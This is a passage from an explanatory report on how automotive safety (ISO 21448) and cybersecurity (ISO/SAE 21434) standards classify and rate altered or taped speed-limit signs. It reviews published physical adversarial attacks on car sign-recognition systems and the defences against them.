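| Impact rating | Rates safety, financial, operational and privacy damage from negligible to severe | Severe for safety |
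| Attack path analysis | Sets out the actions an attacker would take | Find a pattern that works, tape it to the sign and wait for a suitable car |
| Attack feasibility rating | Rates each path from very low to high | Depends on the rating method |
| Risk value | Combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5 | Between 2 and 5 |
| Risk treatment | Decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | For example, reduce it by checking the reading against a map |

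The damage depends on the function as much as on the sign. Khan and Vijay's speed assistance never speeds a car up, so the same tape would do little harm there, and the analyst would have to look for a sign that makes the car brake. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes four attacker aims that help in listing threat scenarios: hiding a sign, creating an object that the car takes for a sign, making the car read any wrong sign, and making it read a particular wrong sign. A SOTIF analysis of the same car would also find the resulting accidents, but it would start from hazardous behaviour rather than the attacker's intentions.

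Several attack paths can lead to the same threat scenario. Instead of tape, the attacker could use paint, cover the sign with a printed copy of another, or project an image onto it. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that the analyst uses the highest feasibility rating among the paths, so a single easy path determines the result. The SOTIF calculation instead adds up the contributions of several triggering conditions.

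*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes four options for treating a risk. The manufacturer can avoid the risk by removing its source, for example by never letting a sign alone raise the car's speed. It can reduce the risk with countermeasures, share it through contracts or insurance, or retain it if the impact and the feasibility of an attack are low. Insurance would pay for an injury outside the school but would not make one less likely. If the manufacturer retains the risk on the basis of assumptions, it has to record its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it may then monitor.

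Most ways to reduce the risk are already familiar from SOTIF work, including the map check, a limit on acceleration and better training images. Kühr and colleagues found no study that dealt only with defences in the physical world, such as on the sign itself, so for now the defences mostly have to be in the car. They also argue that research on making cameras robust to bad conditions can help against attacks, and show how a camera technique for scenes with both very bright and very dark areas mitigates attempts to blind the sensor. Separate teams could therefore end up changing the same software, which would make dividing the work more expensive, though not necessarily wrong.

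### How easy the tape looks

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three example methods. The most detailed one adds up points for the time, expertise, product knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment the attack requires. According to Breier and Hou, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The next table applies their point values to three people who might tape the sign. The levels are illustrative. All three people rely on public knowledge and have an easy window of opportunity, because a road sign stands in the open but a passer-by might see them taping it.

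| Factor | Copies a published pattern | Expert finds a pattern within a month | Expert needs up to six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 1 | 15 | 28 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Very low |
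| Risk value at severe impact | 5 | 4 | 2 |

An attack with tape looks easy mainly for the person in the first column, who already has a pattern that works. Breier and Hou find the same jump for hardware attacks, because the first attacker may need months, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. The example scale gives 4 points for up to a month and 17 for up to six months. Publishing a pattern could therefore raise a risk from 2 to 5, although neither the car nor the road has changed. For the cybersecurity side, this is an argument for the method, because the rating reflects what attackers know. However, a rating from the year of the car's release may be worthless later, unless the manufacturer keeps reassessing the risk.

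Copying may also be harder than the first column suggests. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks on commercial cars and did not find that they generalised across vehicle models and sign types. Someone copying an attack therefore needs a pattern that works on the targeted car model and sign type. This protects the individual car better than it protects the public, because an attacker who doesn't care which car crashes can wait for a vulnerable one.

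A feasibility rating also does not measure motive. Almost anyone could put tape on a speed sign or remove the sign, but few people seem to have a reason to do either. A high rating is therefore a good reason to examine the camera software, but it does not show that attacks are likely.

### An attacker who never touches the car

Another example method is much simpler, because it rates an attack only by the attacker's route of access. Network access gets a high feasibility rating, adjacent access medium, local access low, and physical access very low. These categories describe access to the vehicle's electronics, but the person with the tape touches the sign, and the car's camera brings the false information into the vehicle.

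An analyst could defend any of the four:

| Route | Reason for choosing it | Feasibility | Risk value at severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The attacker has to go and handle an object | Very low | 2 |
| Local | The attacker works on the spot, without a network | Low | 3 |
| Adjacent | The tape works only within the camera's range, like a short-range radio signal | Medium | 4 |
| Network | The attacker can affect any passing car without touching it | High | 5 |

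Physical access, the lowest rating, is probably the worst choice for tape on a sign, although it is the most tempting because security researchers call this a "physical" attack. The method presumably rates physical access low because an attacker has to reach each vehicle, whereas one piece of tape can affect every passing car that runs the same software. Adjacent access is perhaps the nearest fit, but it describes a connection to a nearby device, and a camera has no connection to the sign it sees.

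The third method has the same difficulty. It uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for rating software flaws, and multiplies numbers for the attack's route, its complexity, the privileges it requires and whether someone else must act. Breier and Hou calculate that an attack with physical access can score at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. The maximum for adjacent access is 2.84. Classifying the tape as adjacent rather than physical access can therefore triple the score before anyone has tested the camera software.

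In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), engineers in the field, criticise the low rating for physical attacks on other grounds. They argue that it is misleading for engine control units, because the attacker is often the owner, who has the car and unlimited time. They add that it also limits the assurance level, which sets how rigorous the security work should be, to the second-lowest of four levels. They propose correcting the ratings with social media data on which attacks people discuss. That could work for engine tuning, which has an active market, but there is no obvious market for taped speed signs.

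*In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, by Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, cites research showing that the three methods are not equivalent or interchangeable. It also points out that the standard sets no thresholds for action, so each company can decide how to treat a given risk. One manufacturer could therefore rate the taped sign 5 and redesign its speed control, while another rates it 2 and retains the risk, and both could say they had followed ISO/SAE 21434.

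This is the weakest part of the case for cybersecurity. Its supporters can fairly reply that the methods are only examples, and that a company can use the points method for signs and document why. But that reply implies that the standard needs an additional rule for attacks that reach a car through what its camera sees.

### What regulators ask for

UN Regulation No. 155 gives the cybersecurity approach legal force. To get type approval, manufacturers need a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the whole vehicle. According to Costantino and colleagues, the regulation is binding in more than 55 countries, and in the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024. It also lists threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not. If an attacked sign belongs in the mandatory risk assessment, an authority can ask the manufacturer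 what it has done about such attacks.

The regulation's list does not settle whether an altered sign belongs on it. Breier and Hou mention entries on stolen cryptographic keys, test ports that developers left in place and manipulated electronic hardware. The closest entry to a taped sign is probably the one that includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for which the regulation gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. Tape on a sign similarly manipulates what a camera collects, but the magnet acts on a part of the car, and the regulation treats the example as physical tampering with the vehicle.

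The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, but its road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, addresses signs more explicitly than those regulations do. Its 2022 guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, advises manufacturers to consider the manipulation of sensor signals, and lists road sign modification alongside false satellite-navigation signals, camera blinding, and the jamming of radar and laser scanners. This is clear official support for treating maliciously altered signs as a cybersecurity matter, but the guidance is voluntary and sets no limit on how easily a modified sign may mislead a car.

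## The case for judging altered signs by their effect

A camera records how a sign looks but not what caused it to look that way. Suppose three 30 signs each have a dark line that closes the open side of the 3, making it look like an 8. A teenager sprayed the line on one sign, a storm stuck a strip of bark to another, and someone who wanted cars to crash put tape on the third. If the lines look alike, the camera software receives nearly the same image each time and will probably read 80 at all three signs or at none. A car that speeds up endangers the same people whatever caused the line.

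On this view, the cause of a line on a sign should not decide which engineers deal with it, because the safe response is always for the car not to speed up. The European Commission took a similar approach to speed assistance when it listed vandalised and manipulated signs alongside bad weather. However, the argument covers only the seconds in which the car has to act. Afterwards the cause matters, because a road crew can clean off paint or bark and need do nothing more, whereas a person who put tape on the sign may come back.

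### What the wording of ISO 21448 includes

The text supports this view. ISO's introduction does not mention how triggering conditions come about, so tape on a sign can be a triggering condition just as bark can. Its examples of what can go wrong include a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly and one that lacks robustness to variations in sensor input, and neither example depends on why the input varied.

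The table that matches causes to standards also supports this case. One row assigns the impact of the vehicle's surroundings to ISO 21448, among other standards, and gives passive infrastructure as an example. ISO doesn't define passive infrastructure there, but road signs are an obvious candidate, since a separate row covers infrastructure that communicates with the car. Another row includes foreseeable misuse "by other road participants", so the person who causes the problem need not be the driver. A further row assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448 alone.

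An altered sign can therefore match several rows at once:

| Row in ISO's table | Storm damage | Graffiti | Attacked sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle surroundings, including passive infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the exclusion of threats prevails |
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same reservation |
| Foreseeable misuse by other road participants | No | Doubtful | No, if there is intent to harm |
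| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | No | No | Yes, on the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 |

ISO does not say that an event belongs to only one row. An attacked sign fits the description of both a triggering condition in ISO 21448 and a threat in ISO/SAE 21434. It falls outside ISO 21448 only because the scope clause excludes cybersecurity threats.

Supporters of inclusion can read that exclusion as removing the attacker and the plan from the analysis, but not the weakness in the software, because graffiti and dirt can trigger the same weakness. A manufacturer that has dealt with dark lines across digits has then also dealt with many taped signs.

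This reading leaves the exclusion with very little effect, since an engineer could redescribe any attack through a sensor as an impact of the surroundings. Readers usually let a specific exclusion override a general rule, and the table is in an introduction, which sets no requirements. The text therefore strongly supports covering storm damage and graffiti, but only weakly supports covering attacked signs. This argument is most useful against a company that would send every altered sign to its security team.

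### Whether a prank is misuse or a threat

ISO adds in a note that foreseeable misuse excludes intentional alterations to the system's operation. On a narrow reading, the note does not cover someone who changes a sign with a marker pen, because that person does not alter the system itself. On a broad reading it does, because the system's operation includes what the car does, and the changed sign affects that. The 2021 draft slightly supports the broad reading, because it classed the fake hand as feature abuse even though the hand also changed only what a sensor received.

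Suppose a boy, a student and a man with a grudge each use the same pen to change a speed limit sign from 30 to 80. The boy wants to amuse his friends and has never thought about the cameras in cars. The student wants to see whether cars speed up and expects the drivers to brake in time, while the man wants a crash.

The boy's sign, like other graffiti, is part of the surroundings. It is neither a threat under ISO/SAE 21434 nor, strictly, misuse. The student's prank is a threat because he deliberately tries to corrupt the car's speed-limit value. Because he does not intend harm, it could also be foreseeable misuse if a person standing beside a road counts as a road participant. The man's sign is a threat but is not misuse, because he intends harm.

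So the classification depends on facts about the person who altered the sign. A manufacturer analysing a car before sale has no such person to examine and can only consider what signs might look like. This seems the best practical reason to start from the altered sign rather than the motive, even if the scope clause implies otherwise.

### Separate requirements for software that learns

Some researchers think neither standard is enough, because software that learns from examples has weaknesses that cause both accidents and openings for attack. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, examine five such weaknesses in the neural networks that interpret camera images for automated cars:

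- poor generalisation to unfamiliar situations
- heavy demand for computing power
- decisions that people cannot explain
- high confidence in implausible results
- lack of robustness to disturbed inputs

They define lack of robustness to include deliberate attacks, so dirt and tape on a sign expose the same weakness.

They compare eight standards and technical reports, along with the EU's AI Act, and conclude that these do not fully cover the five weaknesses. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, although the introduction to ISO 21448 refers to machine learning. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guide to the risks of machine learning. ANSI/UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, explicitly identifies neural networks' vulnerability to attacks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Their brief comparison mostly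 shows whether a document addresses a weakness, not how much it requires of a manufacturer.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 to the functional insufficiencies of AI systems and ISO 26262 to their malfunctions. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, its recommended measures include redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of images, such as signs with artificial dirt, to the training data. In a draft of August 2024, ISO also listed robust learning and ways to handle inputs unlike the training data. These measures appear in an annex that sets no requirements.

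ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers have to build a safety argument for their own system. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a manufacturer can argue that its sign reader is robust enough, but it doesn't specify how many altered signs the software has to read.

The document's scope does not mention attacks, such as deliberately crafted inputs. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour that results from output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. A false reading of 80 is an output insufficiency whether bark or tape caused it, so the scope fits the view that altered signs should be judged by their effect. Unlike ISO 21448, it does not exclude cybersecurity threats. However, the introduction's table of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434, so the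 document offers no obvious link to the people who analyse attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and similar standards. If a company considers taped signs only in its security analysis, the engineers who apply ISO/PAS 8800 may therefore never receive a hazard that calls for robustness to tape. They will receive one if the safety analysts have recorded the same misreading for dirt or graffiti. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, so its treatment of attacks could still change.

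### A US risk profile and its audits

Carlton and Eshete (2023) put damaged and sabotaged signs in the same row of a risk table in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*. The profile applies the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, to sign readers in vehicles at automation level 3 and above. NIST hosts a copy, but the document is labelled a thesis and numbered version 0.0. NIST (2025) describes its collection of use cases as examples of how other organisations apply the framework, so the profile is probably best read as a proposal, not official guidance.

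Carlton and Eshete score each risk by adding a likelihood from 1 to 4 to an impact from 1 to 3:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree or other object hides the sign | 3 | 3 | 6 (critical) | Check against navigation data |
| Sign has fallen | 2 | 3 | 5 (high) | Check against navigation data |
| Sign damaged or tampered with | 1 | 3 | 4 (moderate) | Mitigate, with no example plan |
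| Software misclassifies a vandalised, weathered or ageing sign | 1 | 3 | 4 (moderate) | Watch |

Damage and tampering are filed together under cyberattack, system failure and environmental factors. Checking signs against navigation data would also help with a tampered sign, but the profile requires a response plan only for high and critical risks. Vandalism appears in two rows with different responses, so a company that copied the table could justify either acting on a vandalised sign or only monitoring it.

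The profile's test for altered signs ignores what caused the alteration. Developers would measure how well and how quickly the system identifies such signs and compare the results with a person's, for example on a sign with a sticker that a person could easily read past. The test is sensible for stickers that fool only software, but it is less useful for a 30 repainted so neatly that people also read it as 80, because a car that made the same mistake would do no worse than the person.

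Carlton and Eshete want the system to perform more than ten times better than a human driver. They cite their own survey, in which 57 per cent of respondents would not fully trust an automated car even if it drove ten times better than a person. That limit is hard to prove for altered signs. If people misread one stickered sign in 1,000, the car could misread one in 10,000. Supporting that rate again takes about 30,000 different signs without an error.

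The profile also contains proposals for audits. Auditors would examine the design, development, deployment and operation of the sign reader, check compliance with the law, and make sure staff receive regular training. Developers should write test plans that auditors can easily follow and use measurements that a third party can check. Other proposals are only questions for the company to answer, such as whether auditors from outside the sign-recognition team will review the test results, whether anyone can audit a supplier's components, and whether third-party auditors will review the system after it goes into use.

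An auditor could use this to find out whether a company had tested altered signs at all. But "outside the team" may still mean inside the company. The profile's table of legal requirements and voluntary standards also lists neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/SAE 21434, so an auditor who worked from that table alone would not ask which of the two the company had applied to a taped sign.

### One hazard with two causes

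A company can follow both standards and still cover an altered sign in one joint safety and security analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues propose a workflow in which the safety and security analysts start from the same description of the system. The safety analysts identify hazards while the security analysts identify what an attacker might compromise. Each group rates its findings by its own method, and at the end they compare the safety goals with the security goals.

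The system in the paper recognises traffic signs among other tasks, but the paper's examples of physical attacks involve other objects, such as a sticker on a vehicle that makes the software detect an empty road. The safety half of the paper uses the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, which deals with faults. A sign reader that misreads a dirty or taped sign without having a fault fits ISO 21448 better, so the following illustration uses the ratings in ISO 21448.

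A level 2 car that sets its speed from signs approaches a school at 50 km/h. The limit drops to 30, but the software misreads the sign as 80. Accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the car reaches 80 km/h about 100 metres after the sign. A child then steps into the road 30 metres ahead, and the driver takes one second to start braking at 7 m/s². From 30 km/h the car would stop in about 13 metres, and from 50 km/h in about 28 metres, just short of the child. From 80 km/h it would hit the child at about 70 km/h.

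| Step | Dirt on the 30 sign | Tape on the 30 sign |
|---|---|---|
| System | Function that sets the speed from signs | The same |
| Starting point | Triggering condition: dirt closes the open side of the 3 | Threat scenario: somebody closes the 3 so that the software reports 80 |
| Hazardous behaviour | Car speeds up near a school | The same |
| Rating | Severity and controllability above zero, so the risk needs an acceptance criterion | Severe impact and, once a working pattern is public, high feasibility |
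| Goal | Car does not speed up for a limit that does not exist | The same |

Both columns lead to the requirement that the car must not speed up for a sign unless a second source, such as the map, confirms the higher limit. With this rule, the car stays at 50 km/h outside the school, as it would if it had missed the sign. That is still too fast, and the developers need a separate measure for missed signs, but the car no longer speeds up by another 30 km/h. The rule is somewhat inconvenient when the map is out of date, because the car stays slow after a real increase in the limit until the driver presses the accelerator.

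The requirement is also easy to test. Engineers can feed a false 80 to the speed control while the map shows 30, or shows nothing, and check that the car does not accelerate. The test needs no altered signs, and the result also applies to misreadings with causes nobody has thought of. The test report would contain no patterns that could help an attacker, which removes one of the reasons for keeping the security work separate. Engineers would still have to test the camera software on altered signs, because a car that often ignores real limits is of little use.

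The remaining risk differs between the two causes. The rule fails where the map also wrongly shows 80. For dirt, the company can argue that the misreading and the map error are unrelated and rarely coincide, but an attacker who can look up the map can choose a road where it is wrong. The company can therefore write one requirement for both causes, but it needs a separate argument for each that the requirement is enough.

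### Blurred responsibility and false probabilities

Those who prefer separate analyses can object that a merged analysis makes it unclear who has to act. In the profile by Carlton and Eshete, for example, the row on damaged and tampered signs lists system operators, end users and the general public as the people affected. It lists no engineers or cybersecurity staff, although cyberattack is one of its categories. The row on misclassified signs, which assumes no adversary, does include designers, testers, cybersecurity staff and model engineers. A company that assigned work by these lists would not assign tampered signs to anyone who could change the software.

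A merged analysis can also assign attacks a probability that nobody has measured. Carlton and Eshete give damage and tampering a single likelihood, "unlikely". Ordinary damage is presumably more common than sabotage, and if it were rated as likely as a hidden sign, it would score 6 instead of 4 and need a response plan. The likelihood of sabotage can change as soon as somebody publishes a working pattern, so one rating cannot describe both damage and sabotage.

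The ratings in Pavlitska and colleagues have a related problem, even though the paper keeps the two methods in separate tables. The safety table includes an exposure rating for inputs that an attacker has crafted. Exposure can measure how often cars drive past a school, but not how often somebody will tape the sign there. In the security table, the threat from unfamiliar objects gets medium feasibility because such inputs are rare. But an attacker can make a rare object on purpose, so rarity limits only accidents. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the risk levels are their own subjective judgements, not based on incident data or the views of several experts.

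Despite both problems, the analysts can share the description of the system, the hazardous behaviour and the requirement, and keep their ratings separate, without repeating the whole analysis. In the school example, the safety team could own the speed rule and show that dirt and map errors rarely coincide. The security team could watch for published patterns and have the authority to reopen the rule when one appears. Somebody has to write this division down, or each team may assume that the other has tested the tape.

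Sharing one requirement works best where the car can do something safe without knowing what the sign shows. At a speed sign, it can avoid speeding up. But if the software fails to detect a stop sign and the map lacks it too, the car will drive on, and the developers can only make the software better at detecting altered signs. Their test plan then depends on the cause again. For hedges and dirt, they can test a fair sample of real signs, but for tape they need people who are trying to hide the sign from the camera.

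## Whether accidental and deliberate sign errors can be separated

If software trained to read dirty signs could also read signs with tape on them, a manufacturer could run one set of tests for both, and the cause of an altered sign would matter much less. Pavlitska and colleagues give a reason to expect this, since they trace accidents and attacks to the same sensitivity to small disturbances. Even with this shared weakness, software that improves on one kind of sign may not improve on the other.

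### Signs in rain, snow and fog

The worst results come from tests on single images. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of about 2.2 million images of 14 kinds of sign. The collection includes 12 kinds of disturbance, such as weather, blur and partial covering, each at five strengths. They trained a small neural network on 19,610 undisturbed images and tested it on snow and rain, with 3,334 images at each strength. It read 57.9 per cent of the signs correctly in the heaviest rain and fewer than 70 per cent in the heaviest snow. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average, which weakens any rule that ignores only low-confidence readings.

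Systems that watch a sign for several seconds do far better. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that combines a camera with a laser scanner, using data from more than 60 countries. It missed 0.52 per cent of signs in clear weather, 0.72 per cent in fog, which lowers the camera's contrast and scatters the laser light, 0.34 per cent in moderate rain and 0.27 per cent in heavy snow. The paper reports that signs are also easy to find at night, because they reflect the headlights and cars drive more slowly, which gives the system more views of each sign. Slower driving may also explain the low miss rate in snow.

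These figures cover missed signs, not misread ones, so they can't be compared directly with the 57.9 per cent. A miss rate of 0.52 per cent is still about one sign in 190, while the earlier stop-sign example allowed one in 10,000 with a supervising driver.

Poor focus and obstructed glass may deserve more attention than weather. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 openly available AI models on the same questions about clean and disturbed videos. Obstructed glass caused the largest loss of accuracy in all 23 models, and poor focus the second largest in 22. On the easiest questions, obstructed glass lowered accuracy by 27.1 percentage points. In the driving videos, snow lowered it by 9.5 points, rain by 8.9, fog by 8.7 and darkness by 6.4. The models were answering questions about scenes, not reading signs, but a sign-reading system also has to work through a windscreen that gets dirty.

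### Altered signs, from the laboratory to the road

The best-known test of altered signs dates from 2017, with a final version in 2018. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and image software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, according to Schneier on Security's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017). The researchers had full access to the software, which a roadside attacker would not have, and they did not test a production car.

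In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), engineers at the car supplier Harman, created about 1,500 speed signs with faint patterns and displayed them on a television screen in front of a camera. About 100 of them fooled a second classifier from more than nine in ten viewing positions. The engineers picked a smaller set of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove a production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h. Around 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, most of them on almost every lap. The rate for untested patterns would have been much lower, since these signs had already passed two rounds of selection.

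Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as failed when the car did not react to the sign at all. To a security researcher, ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence, but in a safety analysis it counts as a missed speed limit.

The security company McAfee published the best-known test on a production car in February 2020. It used two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier. The researchers put four stickers on a 35 mph sign and gradually reduced them to one short strip of black tape on the 3, which the car still read as 85. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports 25 misreadings in 43 tests of this version (58 per cent), among 125 tests of various designs over four days. After each misreading, the cruise control set the wrong speed, but only when the driver double-tapped a lever. In the demonstration,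 the driver braked at about 50 mph.

The result applied to old hardware. McAfee briefly tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera and could not fool it, and Mobileye said newer versions dealt with such cases. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time".

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, covers more cars. The researchers tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, with patterns meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the camera. They used three published attack methods, each prepared on two research models, which gave 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. They drove past each combination three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, and never worked in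 the other 28.

Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any single combination, because the true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But 28 failures out of 30 show a clear trend. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when a pattern made for one research model was tried on another. One of the three methods came from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, which had reported success against one unnamed production car. The method failed on all four cars here, although the researchers had to rebuild it because the original code was not public.

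### What a car remembers

The researchers found that the system in three of the four cars stores a detected sign until the car has passed it, which is one likely reason for the failures. When the testers showed the car a sign for one second, hid it, waited a minute and drove on, the car still displayed the sign at the right place.

This makes a sign harder to hide than to fake. To hide a sign, an attacker has to succeed at every moment of the approach, because the car remembers a sign after one good view, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. If the approach contains five such moments and an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent, while the chance that a false sign gets through at least once is 97 per cent.

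The three methods hid a stop sign in 57, 87 and 48 per cent of camera frames when tested on research models to which the attacker had full access. Taking into account a system's memory of signs it has already detected, the researchers estimate that the methods would hide the sign for a whole approach in only 7, 45 and 5 per cent of cases. The second method can also produce false signs, and the researchers estimate that this would succeed in 88 per cent of cases.

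A later test on production cars fits this pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a text-to-image model to create objects that cars misidentify as signs. Cars from two leading brands drove past each object ten times on a sunny afternoon and displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing warning in 97 per cent of runs.

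Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. One of the four cars did not remember stop signs, and all six attacks on it failed. Both successful attacks were on a car that did remember them. The attacks probably also failed because the cars' software differs from the research models used to prepare the patterns, and a manufacturer can't assume that its own software differs in a way that prevents such attacks.

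The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, so a sign that came into view at 50 metres stayed in view for about 22 seconds. At 25 mph it would be in view for less than five seconds, so the camera would have fewer chances to detect it.

None of the 30 combinations was meant to make a car read one limit as another, which is the kind of attack that McAfee demonstrated and the kind that matters for a taped 30 sign. According to the researchers, the car in such an attack would show the limit it read last before the sign if later readings replace earlier ones in its memory, and the limit it read first if they don't.

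Memory affects accidental errors in the same way. A hedge that hides a sign for most of the approach does little harm if the camera gets one clear view, but a billboard can cause an error if the camera mistakes it for a speed limit just once. For the car, how long a disturbance lasts therefore matters more than who caused it. Glare usually passes within a second or two, but dirt and tape stay on the sign for the whole approach, so waiting for a better view does not help.

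### Mobileye's reply

A Mobileye spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company did not consider McAfee's altered sign an adversarial attack on its camera, because stickers on signs "can confuse a human eye." MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports the stronger claim that even a person would read the taped sign as 85. On this view, an altered sign is an attack only if it misleads machines but not people.

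There seems to be no published test of whether drivers misread the taped sign. McAfee wrote that many people who saw it did not realise that anyone had altered it, but they may have seen either an ordinary 35 or an ordinary 85. The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla* says that McAfee wanted changes that would leave the sign easy for people to read as 35, which is an aim and not a result. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* asserts that no sober, sighted person would be fooled, but its writer was giving his opinion of a photograph, as Mobileye's spokesperson may have been.

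People can also see what confuses a machine without being confused themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), psychologists used 100 handwritten digits altered so that a neural network misread them. Earlier research had found that people still read such digits correctly. When asked to guess which digit the network had read each one as, 89 per cent of participants did better than chance. Someone who understands how the taped 3 could pass for an 8 may likewise still read it as a 3. A driver who glimpses it at 40 mph has less time to look, but also knows what kind of road it is and would probably doubt a limit of 85.

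Even if Mobileye was right about the tape, its dividing line would not separate accidents from attacks, because some deliberate changes mislead both people and machines and some accidental ones mislead only machines. Attackers have good reason to look for changes that people overlook. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) used ink that is invisible until ultraviolet light falls on it, and report a success rate of 98.31 per cent in low light. The patterns in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) sit along the edge of the sign, because drivers look at the number or the arrow in the middle.

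| | People misread it too | Only machines misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody meant to mislead | Mud that turns a 3 into an 8 | Number on a billboard, flickering electronic sign |
| Somebody meant to mislead | Limit repainted so neatly that it looks genuine | Ink that shows only under ultraviolet light |

Mobileye draws its line between the columns, whereas ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 divide the work between the rows. Under ISO/SAE 21434's definitions, somebody who repaints a speed limit to make cars speed up is an attacker, however many people also believe the sign. *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis by Gao that the Dutch vehicle authority RDW supported, goes to the opposite extreme from Mobileye and counts even randomly placed stickers as a typical physical attack. Two engineers who disagree about whether the taped sign was "attacked" may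 just be using the word differently.

The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. If people misread a sign too, the picture may not contain enough information to recover the right number, and better camera software won't help much. The car then needs a second source, such as a map, or a rule that flags a limit of 85 on a suburban road as implausible. Mobileye similarly says that autonomous vehicles will use crowdsourced maps as well as sensing. If only machines misread the sign, the picture does contain that information, and better training might help the software use it.

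Mobileye also defended its camera on the ground that it supports human drivers. This is hard to reconcile with its other argument, that the taped sign fools people too. If it does, the driver has also misread the sign and cannot correct the car. A safety analyst would then have to rate such signs as harder to control than those that fool only the camera, which is a reason to include them.

### Whether protection against one carries over to the other

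A common defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images so as to cause as many errors as possible and then teach the network the right answers. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared it with a related method that uses weather in place of deliberate changes. In simplified form, the weather method solves this problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over z in Z of L(f(G(x, z)), y) ]

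Here x is a clean picture of a sign and y is its correct label. G is a program trained on real examples to add snow or rain to a picture, and z sets what the added weather looks like. The network f, with adjustable values θ, classifies the resulting picture, and L measures its error. Training adjusts θ to minimize the error under the worst weather in the permitted range Z.

Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but a different permitted range. In this study, it allowed the brightness of each pixel to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, which is hardly visible. Both kinds of training target only changes within the range the developers chose. A strip of tape changes a few pixels a great deal and leaves the rest unchanged, so it falls outside both ranges.

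| Training | Correct in heaviest rain | Correct in heaviest snow |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 57.9% | Under 70% |
| Tiny deliberate changes to every pixel | 54.0% | Under 70% |
| Generic mixtures of image effects | 29.7% | About 55% |
| Learned weather, chosen at random | 59.2% | 76.1% |
| Learned weather, worst case | 62.8% | 75.8% |

Adversarial training, which adds tiny deliberate changes to the training images, did not protect the network against heavy rain. The network did 3.9 points worse than when trained on clean images alone. It did much worse still when trained with generic mixtures of image effects, which developers often add to make software more robust.

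Training on weather helped considerably in snow but only slightly in rain, although a version trained on milder rain reached 70.2 per cent in the heaviest rain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which uses the same kind of training on the same collection of signs, also reports only modest gains in rain. Searching for the worst weather, as an attacker would search for the worst pattern, was significantly better than choosing weather at random for rain but not for snow.

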